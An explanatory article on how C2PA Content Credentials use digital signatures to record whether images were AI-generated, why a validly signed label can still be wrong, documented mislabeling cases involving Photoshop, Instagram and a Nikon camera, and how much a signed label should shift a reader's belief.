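# When a cryptographically signed claim is wrong about AI involvement

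## What does a digital signature on a claim about AI prove?

A digital signature is a value that a computer calculates from data with a secret key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows whose key signed the data and whether anyone has altered the data since. Camera makers, software companies and AI developers sign records of how images, video and audio were made. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body with more than 500 members according to its *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026). A C2PA record can state that an AI model made an image or that a camera captured it. The signature will still verify if that statement is wrong.

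Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that doesn't sign its files. She opens it in an editing program, straightens the horizon and exports a JPEG. Because of a bug, when the program exports a picture that arrived without a record of its origin, it creates a record that lists the picture as AI-generated and signs it with the software company's key. When a newspaper's picture desk checks the file, the signature verifies, the company's credentials are in order, and the file has not changed since export, but the record falsely attributes the photograph to an AI model.

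In this invented case, nobody forged anything or broke any rule of cryptography, and every check passes. It is an example of a false AI label, a signed claim that AI made or changed content when it did not. The opposite error is a false camera label, a signed claim that a camera captured something when it did not.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, the most common one, gives 256 bits whether the input is a sentence or a feature film. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one pixel of an image gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, so this short number can stand in for a large file.

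To sign data, a person first generates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. With keys of realistic size, nobody can work out the private key from the public one. The key holder's software then computes the hash of the data and combines it with the private key to produce the digital signature.

RSA, one of the three families of signature scheme that C2PA allows, is the easiest to show with small numbers. Take the primes 61 and 53, whose product is 3233. The public key is 3233 together with the exponent 17. The private key is the exponent 2753, which works because 17 × 2753 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 60 × 52. If the hash of the data is 2790, the signer calculates

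2790^2753 mod 3233 = 65

and publishes 65 as the signature. Anyone who wants to check it calculates

65^17 mod 3233 = 2790

and compares the answer with a fresh hash of the data. If somebody has changed the data in the meantime, the fresh hash will be some other number and the comparison fails. With numbers this small an attacker could find the primes in seconds and forge signatures at will, which is why C2PA requires RSA keys of at least 2048 bits. Real schemes also pad the hash before signing it. But the logic is the same, and nothing in it depends on what the data mean. The number 2790 could be the hash of a true sentence or of a false one.

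### Certificates, and how they end

A public key is a number that doesn't identify its owner. A certificate is a signed file that states which person, company or device a public key belongs to. It also contains a serial number, the dates it is valid and the name of the issuer. The issuer is an organisation called a certificate authority, which signs the certificate with its own key and can revoke it. The authority's key needs a certificate too, perhaps from a larger authority, and this forms a chain that must end at something the checker already accepts.

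A trust list contains the certificate authorities whose certificates a validator accepts. A validator is the software that checks a signature, its certificate and the link to the file. C2PA maintains one trust list for signers and another for timestamping services. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, a validator must include C2PA's own list but should let users add other authorities. Two validators can therefore reach different results on the same file even if both work correctly.

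Each certificate has an end date, after which software should accept no new signatures made with it. The sample certificate in C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* runs from June 2022 to August 2030. Expiry is routine and implies no fault. An issuer can also revoke a certificate before it expires, declaring that nobody should trust it any longer, typically because someone has stolen the private key or because the issuer granted the certificate in error.

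A validator can check whether a certificate has been revoked in two ways. It can download and search the authority's full list of revoked certificates, called a certificate revocation list, or it can ask the authority about a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) and get a signed answer. C2PA forbids signing software to use the downloaded lists because this would require fetching the whole list of every authority encountered, and lists can be very large. It recommends that the software send the OCSP query just before signing and attach the answer to the signature, a practice known as stapling.

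Expiry and revocation make it important to know when a signature was made. A signature alone can't prove that, because the signer could write in any date, but a trusted timestamp can. The signing software sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs the two together and sends them back. In C2PA's current scheme, the timestamp covers the signature itself. A manifest without a timestamp stops being valid when the certificate expires or is revoked. With a timestamp, a validator can check indefinitely whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, in version 2.2 of the specification, gives the example of a photograph from a signing camera whose record "would remain valid indefinitely", and the same can be true of the flooded street's wrong record.

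### One manifest from creation to checking

C2PA calls its signed record a manifest, known in consumer products as a Content Credential. Below is a shortened manifest for the flooded street image, with invented names, in the readable form that C2PA defines for export and testing. The actual manifest is binary data inside the JPEG, and the readable form, which is generated from that data, can't be verified on its own.

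```
"claim.v2": {
  "claim_generator_info": { "name": "Example Editor", "version": "3.1" },
  "created_assertions": [
    { "url": "c2pa.actions.v2", "hash": "b64'Qm7x..." },
    { "url": "c2pa.hash.data",  "hash": "b64'f0Lk..." }
  ],
  "signature": "c2pa.signature"
},
"assertions": {
  "c2pa.actions.v2": { "actions": [ {
    "action": "c2pa.created",
    "when": "2026-11-12T09:30:00Z",
    "softwareAgent": { "name": "Example Editor", "version": "3.1" },
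    "digitalSourceType": "trainedAlgorithmicMedia"
  } ] },
  "c2pa.hash.data": { "alg": "sha256", "hash": "b64'Zr9d..." }
},
"signature": {
  "algorithm": "ES256",
  "certificateInfo": {
    "subject": { "O": "Example Software Inc." },
    "issuer":  { "O": "Example Certificate Authority" }
  }
}
```

The editing program starts with the assertions, which are single statements about the file. This manifest has two. One, named `c2pa.hash.data`, contains a hash of the picture, which ties the manifest to this JPEG. Because the manifest sits inside the JPEG, the program leaves it out when computing the hash. The other assertion lists the actions that produced the file. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper based on version 2.4 of the specification, requires the list to begin with either `c2pa.created`, for something new, or `c2pa.opened`,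 for an existing file. The list for the flooded street picture should have begun with `c2pa.opened`, followed by an edit by a person. The bug produced `c2pa.created` and the wrong digital source type, the field that indicates whether content came from a camera, a person's edits or an AI model.

Next the program assembles the claim, which lists every assertion together with its hash. The claim can hold two such lists. C2PA attributes the assertions under `created_assertions` to the signer, but not those under `gathered_assertions`, which came from elsewhere, such as a caption someone typed in. The digital source type of the flooded street is under `created_assertions`, so C2PA attributes it to the signer.

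Then the program signs the claim with the company's private key, adds the certificate and, if it can get one, a trusted timestamp, and embeds everything in the file. One signature is enough because the claim contains the hashes of the assertions, and one assertion contains the hash of the picture. Changing a pixel breaks the match with the picture's hash, and changing an assertion breaks the match with the claim. If an editor at the newspaper notices the error and types the right value into the field, the record becomes invalid even though its statement is now true.

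At the picture desk, the validator recomputes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the one in the claim. It checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, follows the chain of certificates to the trust list, and checks the timestamp and any revocation data. Finally, it recomputes the hash of the picture. It returns a status code for each step, and the picture of the flooded street gets `assertion.hashedURI.match`, `claimSignature.validated`, `signingCredential.trusted` and `assertion.dataHash.match`.

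### The values for AI

The digital source type takes its values from a vocabulary of the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. The July 2026 white paper defines three values for generative AI and gives one for the work of a person.

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A trained model created the whole asset, without existing media as its main input |
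| `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A generative model augmented, corrected or enhanced the asset, for example a photograph combined with AI imagery |
| `compositeSynthetic` | The asset mixes several elements, at least one of them from generative AI |
| `humanEdits` | A person produced the content or made the edit |

The vocabulary also has a value for camera capture, `digitalCapture`, which is where a false camera label would sit.

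These definitions are hard to apply precisely because they describe the asset, while the field belongs to an action. In one of the white paper's own samples, a program opens an existing file and enhances it with AI, and the enhancement is labeled `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, the value for things a model created entirely. Another sample, in which AI removes a tree from the background of a picture, uses `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`. Software that reads the whole list of actions can detect that the enhanced file existed before the model changed it, but software that checks only for the value will classify it as a fully generated image. A reader may therefore be misled even though the signer followed the coalition's sample exactly.

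`humanEdits` can mislead in a similar way. When a person retouches an AI-generated picture, the white paper puts `humanEdits` in the new manifest. The older manifest, which should remain in the same file, records that a model made the original. C2PA's guidance for implementers describes this process, in which each tool adds a manifest to the ones already there. So finding out whether AI made the picture can require reading the file's full history.

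### Integrity, origin and truth

Validating the signature on a claim about AI involvement shows whether anyone has altered the record and who signed it, but not whether the claim is true.

A digital signature is very strong evidence of integrity. Unless SHA-256 or the signature scheme fails, if the hashes and signature check out, the record and the picture are the ones the signer signed.

A digital signature is good evidence of where a claim came from, but it proves less about origin than many readers would guess. Strictly, it shows only that whoever made it could use the private key. Linking that key to a company depends on the certificate authority having checked the applicant and the company having kept the key safe. The signer is a company or a device, and hardly ever the person who took the picture. In its explainer for version 2.4, C2PA describes the private key as belonging to the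 software or hardware that did the work, and notes that the core specification does not directly deal with the identity of people. The photographer in the example signed nothing and may never have seen the claim about her photograph.

A signer can also be responsible for claims about changes it had no way of observing. The explainer gives the example of a picture that someone crops in a program that does not support Content Credentials and then opens in one that does. According to C2PA, the signer of the new manifest "implicitly attests to the crop action", even though the second program could not observe the crop or anything else that happened to the file before it was opened there.

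C2PA's explainer says that Content Credentials offer no "value judgments about whether a given set of provenance data is 'true'". The specification leaves that decision to the consumer, who weighs the signer's identity together with other evidence. "Truth" here can mean that the label correctly identifies whether a model or a camera made the picture, or that the picture shows what people take it to show. A genuine photograph of a staged flood has a correct camera label but still misleads. The explainer separately warns that provenance information alone cannot establish that content is accurate or factual.

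The coalition's terms for the result of a check make it easy to lose sight of this. The specification defines three states:

- A manifest is well-formed if it obeys the rules of structure, with permitted assertions and the required fields in each.
- It is valid if, in addition, nobody has changed it since signing, the signature verifies, the signing took place while the certificate was in date, and the check finds no revocation that counts against the signature.
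- It is trusted if, in addition, the signer's certificate leads back to an authority on the validator's trust list.

Every trusted manifest is valid, and every valid one is well-formed. The flooded street gets the highest rating, "trusted", because that rating describes the signer's certificate, not the signer's claims. A "valid" rating proves even less. The open-source library *c2pa 0.85.2* reports a file as invalid, valid or trusted, and its source code on Docs.rs still counts a manifest as valid if its only failure is a signer outside the trust list. Anyone can make a certificate and sign with it, so a valid manifest may come from a stranger.

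Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification has more than seventy standard failure codes, for malformed assertions, mismatched hashes, missing claims, revoked certificates, broken live video and much else, but none for a false assertion. A validator could hardly have one, because it has only the file, the manifest and some lists of certificates, and none of these can establish whether a woman with a camera was in a flooded street. The nearest code is `assertion.action.malformed`, which a validator reports when, for example, the list of actions begins with something other than `c2pa.created` or `c2pa.opened`. The buggy editor's list began with `c2pa.created`, so it passes this check.

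It would be unfair to blame cryptography for this. A notary who certifies a signature on a letter does not certify what the letter says, and few people blame the notary if the letter turns out to be wrong. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a white paper that summarises a longer technical study, warns that the C2PA standard may mislead users, platforms and policymakers who rely on it too early, and advises against using it for financial disclosures, journalism and legal evidence. That criticism concerns the specifications, but the error in the flooded street example could happen even if they had no flaws. C2PA (2025) notes that it defines how software must build and check manifests but not how each company puts the rules into practice, and the editor's bug is in the company's code.

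## How does a false claim about AI get signed?

In the flooded street example, a bug puts a false statement into the record before the program signs it. Most of the wrong AI labels that people have complained about seem to have other causes. Often the signed statement is true, but a website or reader misinterprets it. A software company can fix a bug, but it has nothing to fix when the record correctly lists a generative tool.

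The table below takes the same photographer's picture through each cause.

| Cause | What happens | The signed statement |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the signing program | She straightens the horizon, and the program signs a record that a model created the picture | False |
| A label that follows the tool | She removes a speck of dust with a generative tool, and the program signs a record of an AI edit | True, but it misleads anyone who takes it to mean an invented scene |
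| A history that keeps a deleted edit | She lets a model add a boat, deletes the boat and exports, and the record still lists AI | True of the work on the file, false of the exported picture |
| A declared source | A designer puts the picture, which has no record, on a poster, and the design program declares it AI-made | False, though no check can detect it |
| A platform's misreading | The record correctly lists a small AI edit, and a social network shows "Made with AI" | True, while the network's own label is false |
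| A camera that signs outside material | A camera accepts a file that it did not capture and signs the result | False |
| A camera pointed at a screen | A camera photographs an AI picture of a flood on a monitor | True, but misleading |

### Bugs in the signing program

Someone outside the company that makes a signing program can rarely prove that the program has a bug, because the user may have caused the same label without noticing. In June, ahweber (2026) complained on Adobe's user forum, in *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on ALL exports*, that Photoshop, Adobe's image editor, had suddenly begun to attach Content Credentials to every exported file, whether or not AI had been used and even with the optional Content Credentials setting turned off. The exports listed Firefly, Adobe's family of generative models. If the complaint is accurate, Photoshop was signing false AI labels in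 bulk.

Another forum member answered the same day that a couple of Photoshop's tools can optionally use Firefly, including the Remove tool, which paints out unwanted objects. ahweber asked how a user was supposed to know that. Nobody in the thread tested a file with a known history, so it is unclear whether Photoshop had a bug or ahweber had used Firefly without knowing it.

*Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a November report from a professional photographer whose clients' pictures had begun to get AI labels on Instagram. He wrote that the pictures came straight from the camera, but that Photoshop 2026 displayed a message about the use of an AI-generated image when he exported them. Because Photoshop also flagged the pictures, the problem was probably in the file and not in Instagram's reading of it. It is unclear whether Photoshop recorded something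 that never happened or whether an AI-made element had entered the working file at some stage.

In other cases it isn't clear that a signature was involved. In *Finding Firefly Data with ExifTool* (2025), tgweber, who contributes photographs to several websites, reports an accusation that Adobe data embedded in some files showed retouching with a Firefly tool. The photographer denies using Firefly. The data may have been a C2PA manifest, but Adobe's programs also write ordinary, unsigned notes into files. In *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024), PetaPixel found the word "firefly" in one such note in a picture that had no C2PA data. Anyone can change an unsigned note with free software, so it is much weaker evidence than a signed manifest of what happened to a picture.

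Reading the credentials in an exported file can show whether a false AI label was signed or only appeared on screen. In *AI edit status shows old heal and clone as AI remove* (2025), a thread on Adobe's forum, a user of Lightroom, Adobe's program for organizing and editing photographs, noticed that its status display described old retouching as "AI Remove". The user had retouched only with the Heal tool, which does not use AI. A new file with a single Heal edit produced the same message, and the user worried that Content Credentials would repeat the mistake. Another member then exported a photograph with an exposure change and some healing, and its credentials correctly listed exposure and healing.

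The same test would settle the Photoshop complaints. A tester would take a file whose whole history is known, edit it once without generative AI, export it, and read the manifest. If the manifest lists an AI model, Photoshop has signed a false statement.

### Labels that follow the tool

Adobe's labeling rule depends on which tool someone used, not on how the picture looks. In a help page on the new AI transparency laws, Adobe says its apps automatically attach C2PA metadata when someone creates or modifies content with a "qualifying" generative tool, and users can't turn this off. Traditional AI-powered features don't qualify. The metadata may include the app, the model, the date and time of the AI use, and whether the model generated all of the content or only modified it.

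Under such a rule, two pictures that look the same can have different records. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) showed this with a photograph of a building that had a tiny speck in it. The magazine removed the speck with Generative Fill, the Photoshop tool that replaces part of a picture with content from a model, and Instagram labeled the uploaded result "Made with AI". When the magazine removed the speck with each of three older tools, the Spot Healing Brush, Content-Aware Fill and the Clone Stamp, the result looked the same, but Instagram added no label.

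Edits made with the same family of models can get different records. When PetaPixel looked inside its test files a month later, the picture edited with Generative Fill had a C2PA manifest that named Firefly. A picture edited with Generative Remove, a Lightroom tool also based on Firefly, had no manifest. Adobe said the tool was still in early access and that Lightroom would attach Content Credentials once the tool became generally available. A missing record can lead readers to conclude wrongly that no AI was involved, though it isn't itself a false claim.

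A record that correctly lists an AI edit is true, however small the edit, but it can mislead readers about how much of a picture AI changed, because a removed speck and an invented building can both appear as a modification with generative AI. C2PA's July 2026 white paper recommends that programs record which region the AI changed. Its sample for the removal of a tree gives a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels, which would be less than one percent of a 24-megapixel photograph. The field is optional, and the manifest remains valid if a tool that doesn't work within clear regions leaves it out.

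Photographers also have trouble finding out which tools count. CAPA's *AI Tool Guidelines* (2025), from the Canadian Association for Photographic Art, list which Photoshop features add Content Credentials. According to the guidelines, Generative Fill, Generative Expand and Generative Upscale add them, but denoising and the Clone Stamp don't. The Remove tool is listed as not adding them only if generative AI is turned off. According to Brinsa, the tool has offered three settings since October 2024: generative AI on, generative AI off, and Auto, in which the software chooses the technology area by area. A photographer who leaves it on Auto can have an accurate record of an AI edit that she didn't know she had made.

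### The New York Times and Photoshop 2027

In November 2026 The New York Times emailed its freelance photographers telling them not to use Photoshop 2027 (version 28.0.0 and later) on assignments for the paper. According to Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026), the email explained that photographers may not notice when the new features use AI, and that using them can leave "metadata identifying photographs as AI-generated". Brinsa describes the restriction as temporary, though Deck's (2026) headline at Nieman Lab, *The New York Times prohibits Adobe Photoshop 2027 for freelance photographers*, makes it sound final.

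The email named no feature, and Adobe had not answered questions from the technology site The Verge when the site published its report on November 24. According to that report, as reproduced on Slashdot, even older options such as automated selection may now belong to Adobe's AI suite. This is hard to reconcile with Adobe's help page, which limits the automatic labels to generative tools. Both can be right if a selection tool uses AI but leaves no label. Photographers have no easy way to find out whether a tool leaves a label except by testing it.

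Nobody has pointed to a Times photograph with a wrong label, so the episode isn't evidence that Photoshop 2027 signs false statements. The Times does not allow generative AI on news photographs, and it could have worried that a photographer would remove something with a generative tool by accident and the label would correctly reveal the breach. It could also have worried that a label would describe a light retouch as if a model had made the picture. That label would be wrong or misleading, and the paper would have to explain it to readers who had never heard of the Remove tool. Banning the whole version guards against both problems.

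Adobe began adding C2PA metadata across its apps in August. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, points out that generative tools in the 2026 version, which the newspaper permits, may write AI labels too. Brinsa tested Photoshop 2027 after an edit with Generative Fill. Every JPEG, PNG and WebP file he exported had the AI record, even though he had set both credential preferences to "None". Photoshop warned him only at export, when the edit was already in the file.

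The law gives software companies a reason to label too much. Adobe links its automatic metadata to the California AI Transparency Act and the EU AI Act, and the anoni.net article says China has required such metadata since September 2025. A company that leaves out a required label may be breaking the law, while the harm from an unnecessary label falls mostly on its customers. Engineers who aren't sure whether a tool requires a label will therefore tend to add one.

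### Edits that stay in the history

Photoshop can also keep a record of AI use after the AI content is gone. ThioJoe (2026), in *Photoshop forces AI-generated label even after AI layers are removed or hidden*, copied a project that Photoshop had flagged, deleted every layer and added a blank white one. On export, Photoshop still displayed the message "An AI-generated image was used in this image". Photoshop apparently flags the project as a whole and never rechecks the flag.

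In the June thread, the forum expert who replied to ahweber said this was normal. He wrote that the mark is permanent, even if the user later removes the AI content, because Content Credentials records that someone used the tool and doesn't track what happens to the result. ahweber objected that this is as inaccurate as saying there is a ball in a box after somebody has taken it out.

Both have a point, because they are talking about different statements. "Someone used a generative tool while working on this file" will always be true of ThioJoe's project, but "This picture contains AI-generated content" is false of a blank white rectangle. Photoshop's message is closer to the second statement, and most people will read an AI label on a finished picture that way too. C2PA's list of actions is a history, which is a good reason to keep the deleted edit in it, but then it has to be clearly worded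 as a history.

Dropping the label when the user deletes the AI content would be risky. Suppose the photographer uses a model to add a boat to the flooded street, merges the boat with the photograph and then paints over most of it. To remove the label safely, the program would have to establish that nothing in the exported picture still depends on the model's output. ThioJoe suggests attaching the flag to each layer, so that an export without the AI layer gets no label. This would work as long as the AI content stays on its own layer. Once the user merges layers, the merged layer would have to inherit the flag, so the whole photograph would stay flagged even after the user had removed every trace of the boat.

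A file can also be labeled AI-generated because it once contained an AI image, even if no part of that image appears in the finished work. In *Photoshop crediting the art I make myself to AI* (2025), an artist who draws by hand in Photoshop reported that it credited her saved files to AI. She had used an AI-generated image only as a reference. An Adobe community manager replied that if she had created the image in Photoshop and used it in the same file, Content Credentials could tag the file as AI-generated even if the image was just a reference layer. A record that the working file once contained an AI image would be true, but "AI-generated" is a false description of the drawing. Hers is one of the clearest cases of harm in these complaints, because she sells her work and said that she had hundreds of wrongly labeled pieces.

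Users disagree about how consistently Photoshop does this. Brinsa found one forum expert who wrote that Photoshop adds the record after any generative use, and another who reported that version 27.8 let him decline it after he had used Generative Remove. No Adobe employee settled the matter. The anoni.net article describes a similar complaint about Lightroom, where an AI label remained on export with Content Credentials switched off. A moderator called this "by design". If that is correct, a bug fix won't remove the label.

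### Sources that the signer declares

Most files in circulation have no manifest. C2PA's July 2026 paper describes one option for a program that combines such a file with others, which is to declare a digital source type on the ingredient (C2PA's term for a file that goes into another). In the paper's example, a program requests a picture from a generator and receives one without a manifest. Because the picture's source is known, the program can declare it AI-generated.

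In that example the signer has good grounds, but the field works the same way when the signer has bad grounds or none. Suppose a designer puts the photograph of the flooded street behind the text of a poster. The design program finds the photograph in a folder of mostly generated backgrounds, declares it `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` and signs the poster. The declaration is false, but the program has worked as intended and no check will fail. A validator that finds an ingredient without a manifest records `ingredient.unknownProvenance`, which means that there is no earlier signature to compare the declaration with. The coalition's rule treats a declaration as an error only if the ingredient also has its own manifest, so it keeps a signer from contradicting an existing record in this field but doesn't prevent a false declaration where no record exists.

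C2PA also allows the field when a program shortens or summarizes part of a long history. Several companies may have signed the original statements, but afterward the reader has only the last company's account of them and may no longer be able to spot a copying mistake.

A signer can instead say that it doesn't know where media came from. According to Fast Company Middle East, Adobe lists imported media, which may already have been through generative AI, as media of unknown origin. This gives the reader less information, but it is true in every case, including the photographer's flood.

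### Platforms that misread a correct record

In the best-documented cases of wrong labels, the record in the file was right. In the spring of 2024, Meta's Instagram began to show "Made with AI" on some posts. The photographer Peter Yan asked Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, why his photograph of Mount Fuji had the label. PetaPixel reported that Yan had used a generative tool to remove a trash bin, but most of the picture was real.

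Meta said only that it relied on "industry-shared signals" and on people's own disclosures. PetaPixel's experiments suggest that Instagram was reading data in the file, not analyzing the picture. When the magazine copied its speck-free photograph into a new document, the label no longer appeared, although the picture was the same. Instagram also labeled pictures from OpenAI's generator DALL-E but not those from the online version of Stable Diffusion, another generator. PetaPixel suspected that Instagram only searched the metadata for certain words, but nobody outside Meta knows whether it also verified any signatures.

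Andy Parsons, who directs Adobe's work on the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group for provenance records, told PetaPixel that platforms should use "made with AI" only for wholly generated images. He wanted people to be able to see the full record for edited pictures. Meta largely conceded the point. Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash* quotes Meta's explanation that minor changes with retouching tools had put standard indicators into files, which its systems then labeled "Made with AI". Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July 2024. According to Brinsa, that September it moved the label into the post's menu for content it detected as AI-edited and kept it visible for content it detected as AI-generated. The new wording is harder to call false but gives readers less information.

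Some of the 2024 cases have no known cause. The skater Julien Cadot couldn't explain why Instagram had labeled his video. PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) describes the photographer Paré, whose pictures got the label after he ran them through an AI noise-removal program. Instagram didn't label screenshots of the same pictures, so something in the original files probably triggered the label. In PetaPixel's later tests, Adobe's AI noise reduction didn't trigger it. It is unknown whether Paré's program wrote a signed manifest, an unsigned note or something else, so his case could fit several of the causes in the table.

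C2PA's July 2026 paper makes it easy for platforms to repeat Instagram's mistake, because its sample for an AI-enhanced existing file uses `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, the value that the paper defines for wholly generated pictures. Applied to the flooded street, and shortened, the sample would look like this:

```
"actions": [
  { "action": "c2pa.opened" },
  { "action": "c2pa.enhanced",
    "softwareAgent": { "name": "Example Editor" },
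    "digitalSourceType": "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" }
]
```

A social network that shows "Made with AI" wherever it finds this value will give the photograph the same label as a picture generated from a text prompt. The editing program followed the coalition's sample and the network followed the coalition's definition, yet the label misleads readers into thinking that a real flood was invented. The same would happen with another sample in the paper, in which a program places a generated picture inside an existing one.

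No single reading of the value fits all the paper's samples. If the value describes only what an action added, it fits the placed picture. It doesn't fit the sample in which AI removes a tree from the background, because the model supplied new pixels there too, but the value is `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`. If the value describes the whole picture, the tree sample is right and the enhancement sample is wrong. The paper is only guidance, and the specification takes precedence, but developers copy samples.

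A platform can avoid the trap by reading the history in order:

1. Look at the first action in the newest manifest. If it is `c2pa.created`, its digital source type describes how the picture began.
2. If it is `c2pa.opened`, treat any AI value on the later actions as an edit. Then go to the manifest of the file that the program opened, and start again.
3. If that file has no manifest, treat the origin as unknown.

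For the enhanced photograph, this method correctly gives an AI edit of a picture of unknown origin. A generated picture that a person later retouched is also correctly identified as AI-made, because the search continues to the older manifest. The method can't help with the original flooded street example, because the buggy program wrote `c2pa.created`, so the signed statement itself is false.

Instagram's labels were wrong again two years after the renaming. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, describes "AI Content" labels on pictures that people had edited with ordinary tools, such as the background remover in the design program Canva, while real AI images went unlabeled. It says the cause is unclear but could be flawed reading of metadata, an overly broad detection model or gaps in the coverage of other companies' tools.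 Each explanation would place the fault differently. If Canva signed a record of an AI edit, Instagram could have exaggerated a true statement, but if a detection model judged the picture itself, there may have been no signed record.

Readers may also see different things on different platforms. LinkedIn says it shows the Content Credentials icon on any image that has them. When Brinsa posted a Photoshop export with a record of AI use to LinkedIn, the icon appeared while he was preparing the post but disappeared once he published it. The icon remained on an image that Firefly had generated.

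### Cameras that sign the wrong thing

PetaPixel proposed in 2024 that Instagram instead label photographs whose records show that nobody has edited them. This only works if the record begins in the camera, and the main risk is then a false camera label.

In September 2025, for example, Adam Horshack reported a flaw in the Nikon Z6 III on the forums of DPReview, a camera website. A firmware update had just added C2PA signing to the camera, which Nikon still described as a beta version. Horshack owned two of the cameras and had turned on signing in only one. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reports that the signing camera's feature for combining pictures accepted a file from the other camera, and that the signing camera then signed the result. His test picture displayed the words "Hacked by Horshack!", a graphic he had made in Photoshop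 and photographed. It passed the check on the Content Authenticity Initiative's public verification site.

Horshack pointed out that he had not broken the cryptography. Both the signature and the camera were genuine. The camera evidently signed any picture it saved as if it had come through its own sensor, even when the combining feature had brought in content from elsewhere. Each function worked as designed, but using them together produced a false statement. Strictly, the record was wrong about which camera had taken the picture, because another Nikon had captured the visible content. PetaPixel noted that the same weakness would let someone pass off an AI-generated image as an authentic photograph.

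The flaw was dangerous mainly because someone could exploit it on purpose, but a photographer with two cameras could also have accidentally produced a wrong record by combining a picture from each. PetaPixel suggested that the camera refuse unsigned files in this feature or not sign combined pictures at all. An update would protect only the cameras whose owners installed it, and Nikon later revoked the certificates it had issued. Both the Nikon flaw and the Photoshop complaints involve software that records something other than what people reading the record assume, though in Nikon's case an outsider proved the fault by building a file whose history he knew.

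*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed in August that an attacker can also get an Android phone's camera system to sign AI-generated images as real photos.

A camera can also sign a misleading picture without any flaw being involved. If someone points a signing camera at a monitor showing an AI picture of a flooded street, the sensor captures the light from the screen, and the camera signs a record with the value `digitalCapture`. That value is true, and the recorded time and camera model may be correct too. An editor at the newspaper who takes the label to mean that a camera was in a flooded street will be wrong, but the record doesn't contain that claim. Stronger protection for the camera's key wouldn't prevent this, and neither would the fixes that PetaPixel proposed for the Nikon, because the picture did come through the lens.

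## How much should a valid signature change what a reader believes?

The picture desk has a file with a valid signature and a record that lists AI, and an editor wants to know how likely it is that AI made the picture. To estimate this, she needs three figures that the signature doesn't provide: how common AI-made images are among the files she receives, how often such images carry a signed AI label, and how often other images carry one by mistake.

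### A labeled image in numbers

Suppose AI made 10% of the images that reach a newspaper, 70% of those carry a signed AI label, and 1% of the rest carry one by mistake. These rates are invented. Out of 10,000 images, AI made 1,000, and 700 of these have the label. Of the other 9,000, 90 have it too. The label therefore raises the probability that an image is AI-made from 10% to about 89% (700 out of 790).

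If AI made only 2% of the images, 140 of the labels are correct and 98 are mistaken, so the share of correct labels falls to about 59%. The software is as reliable as before, but it has fewer AI images to label correctly and more photographs to mislabel.

| Share of images that AI made | Correct labels per 10,000 | Mistaken labels per 10,000 | Chance that a labeled image is AI-made | The same, if only 0.1% get a mistaken label |
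|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,750 | 75 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 700 | 90 | 89% | 99% |
| 2% | 140 | 98 | 59% | 93% |

The general formula is

P = (π × t) / (π × t + (1 − π) × f)

where π is the share of images that AI made, t is the share of those with a label, and f is the share of the other images with a mistaken label. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, use it for software that detects AI images from their pixels. In their example, a detector that catches 90% of AI images and wrongly flags 1% of the others is right about only 48% of the images it flags if AI made 1% of them. The formula works the same way for signed labels.

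In the invented example, AI images are 70 times as likely as others to have a label, so a label multiplies the odds by 70. Odds of 1 to 9 become 70 to 9, and odds of 1 to 49 become 70 to 49. The results differ only because the editor started with different odds.

That starting point varies a lot. AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the British charity Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). Fact-checkers mostly look at material that somebody already doubts, so their share is probably much higher than a picture desk's. In an archive where AI made one picture in a thousand, the invented rates would give 7 correct labels and about 100 mistaken ones per 10,000 pictures, so a labeled picture would most likely be a photograph.

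Checking signatures improves these figures. Suppose that strangers attach forged AI labels to another 1% of the images that AI did not make. Software that ignored signatures would accept 180 wrong labels in the first example, and the chance that a labeled image is AI-made would drop to about 80%. A perfect signature check with a good trust list would remove the 90 forgeries and bring the figure back to 89%. It couldn't raise the figure further, because the other 90 wrong labels come from the real signer.

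The 1% also counts only false labels. Suppose another 5% of the photographs have a correct record of a small generative edit, such as removing a speck of dust. An editor who reads every AI record as "AI made this" would be wrong about those too, and the figure would fall from 89% to about 56%. She can avoid most of this loss by reading what the record lists instead of just checking for an AI label.

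### Nobody has published the error rate

No company or researcher seems to have published how often a deployed product signs a false AI label. The forum complaints about Photoshop don't give a rate, since nobody knows how many exports were labeled correctly, and in most of the threads nobody established that the label was false.

A software company could measure how often its signed labels are false by exporting files whose whole history it knows. If a tester makes n exports and finds no false label, the true rate is probably below 3/n (the usual 95% bound). About 3,000 exports with no false label would be enough to show a rate below 0.1%, and an automated test could run that many for every new version.

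Even a measured average error rate could mislead, because errors from a bug come in clusters. The bug in the flooded street example affects every picture that arrives without a record of its origin, and no others. The company might truthfully report a 1% error rate for the whole program while the rate for this photographer's way of working is 100%. For pictures like hers, the label appears whether or not AI was involved, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and should leave the editor's starting estimate unchanged. But the manifest lists the program and its version, so an editor who has heard about the bug can discount labels from that version and keep trusting the others.

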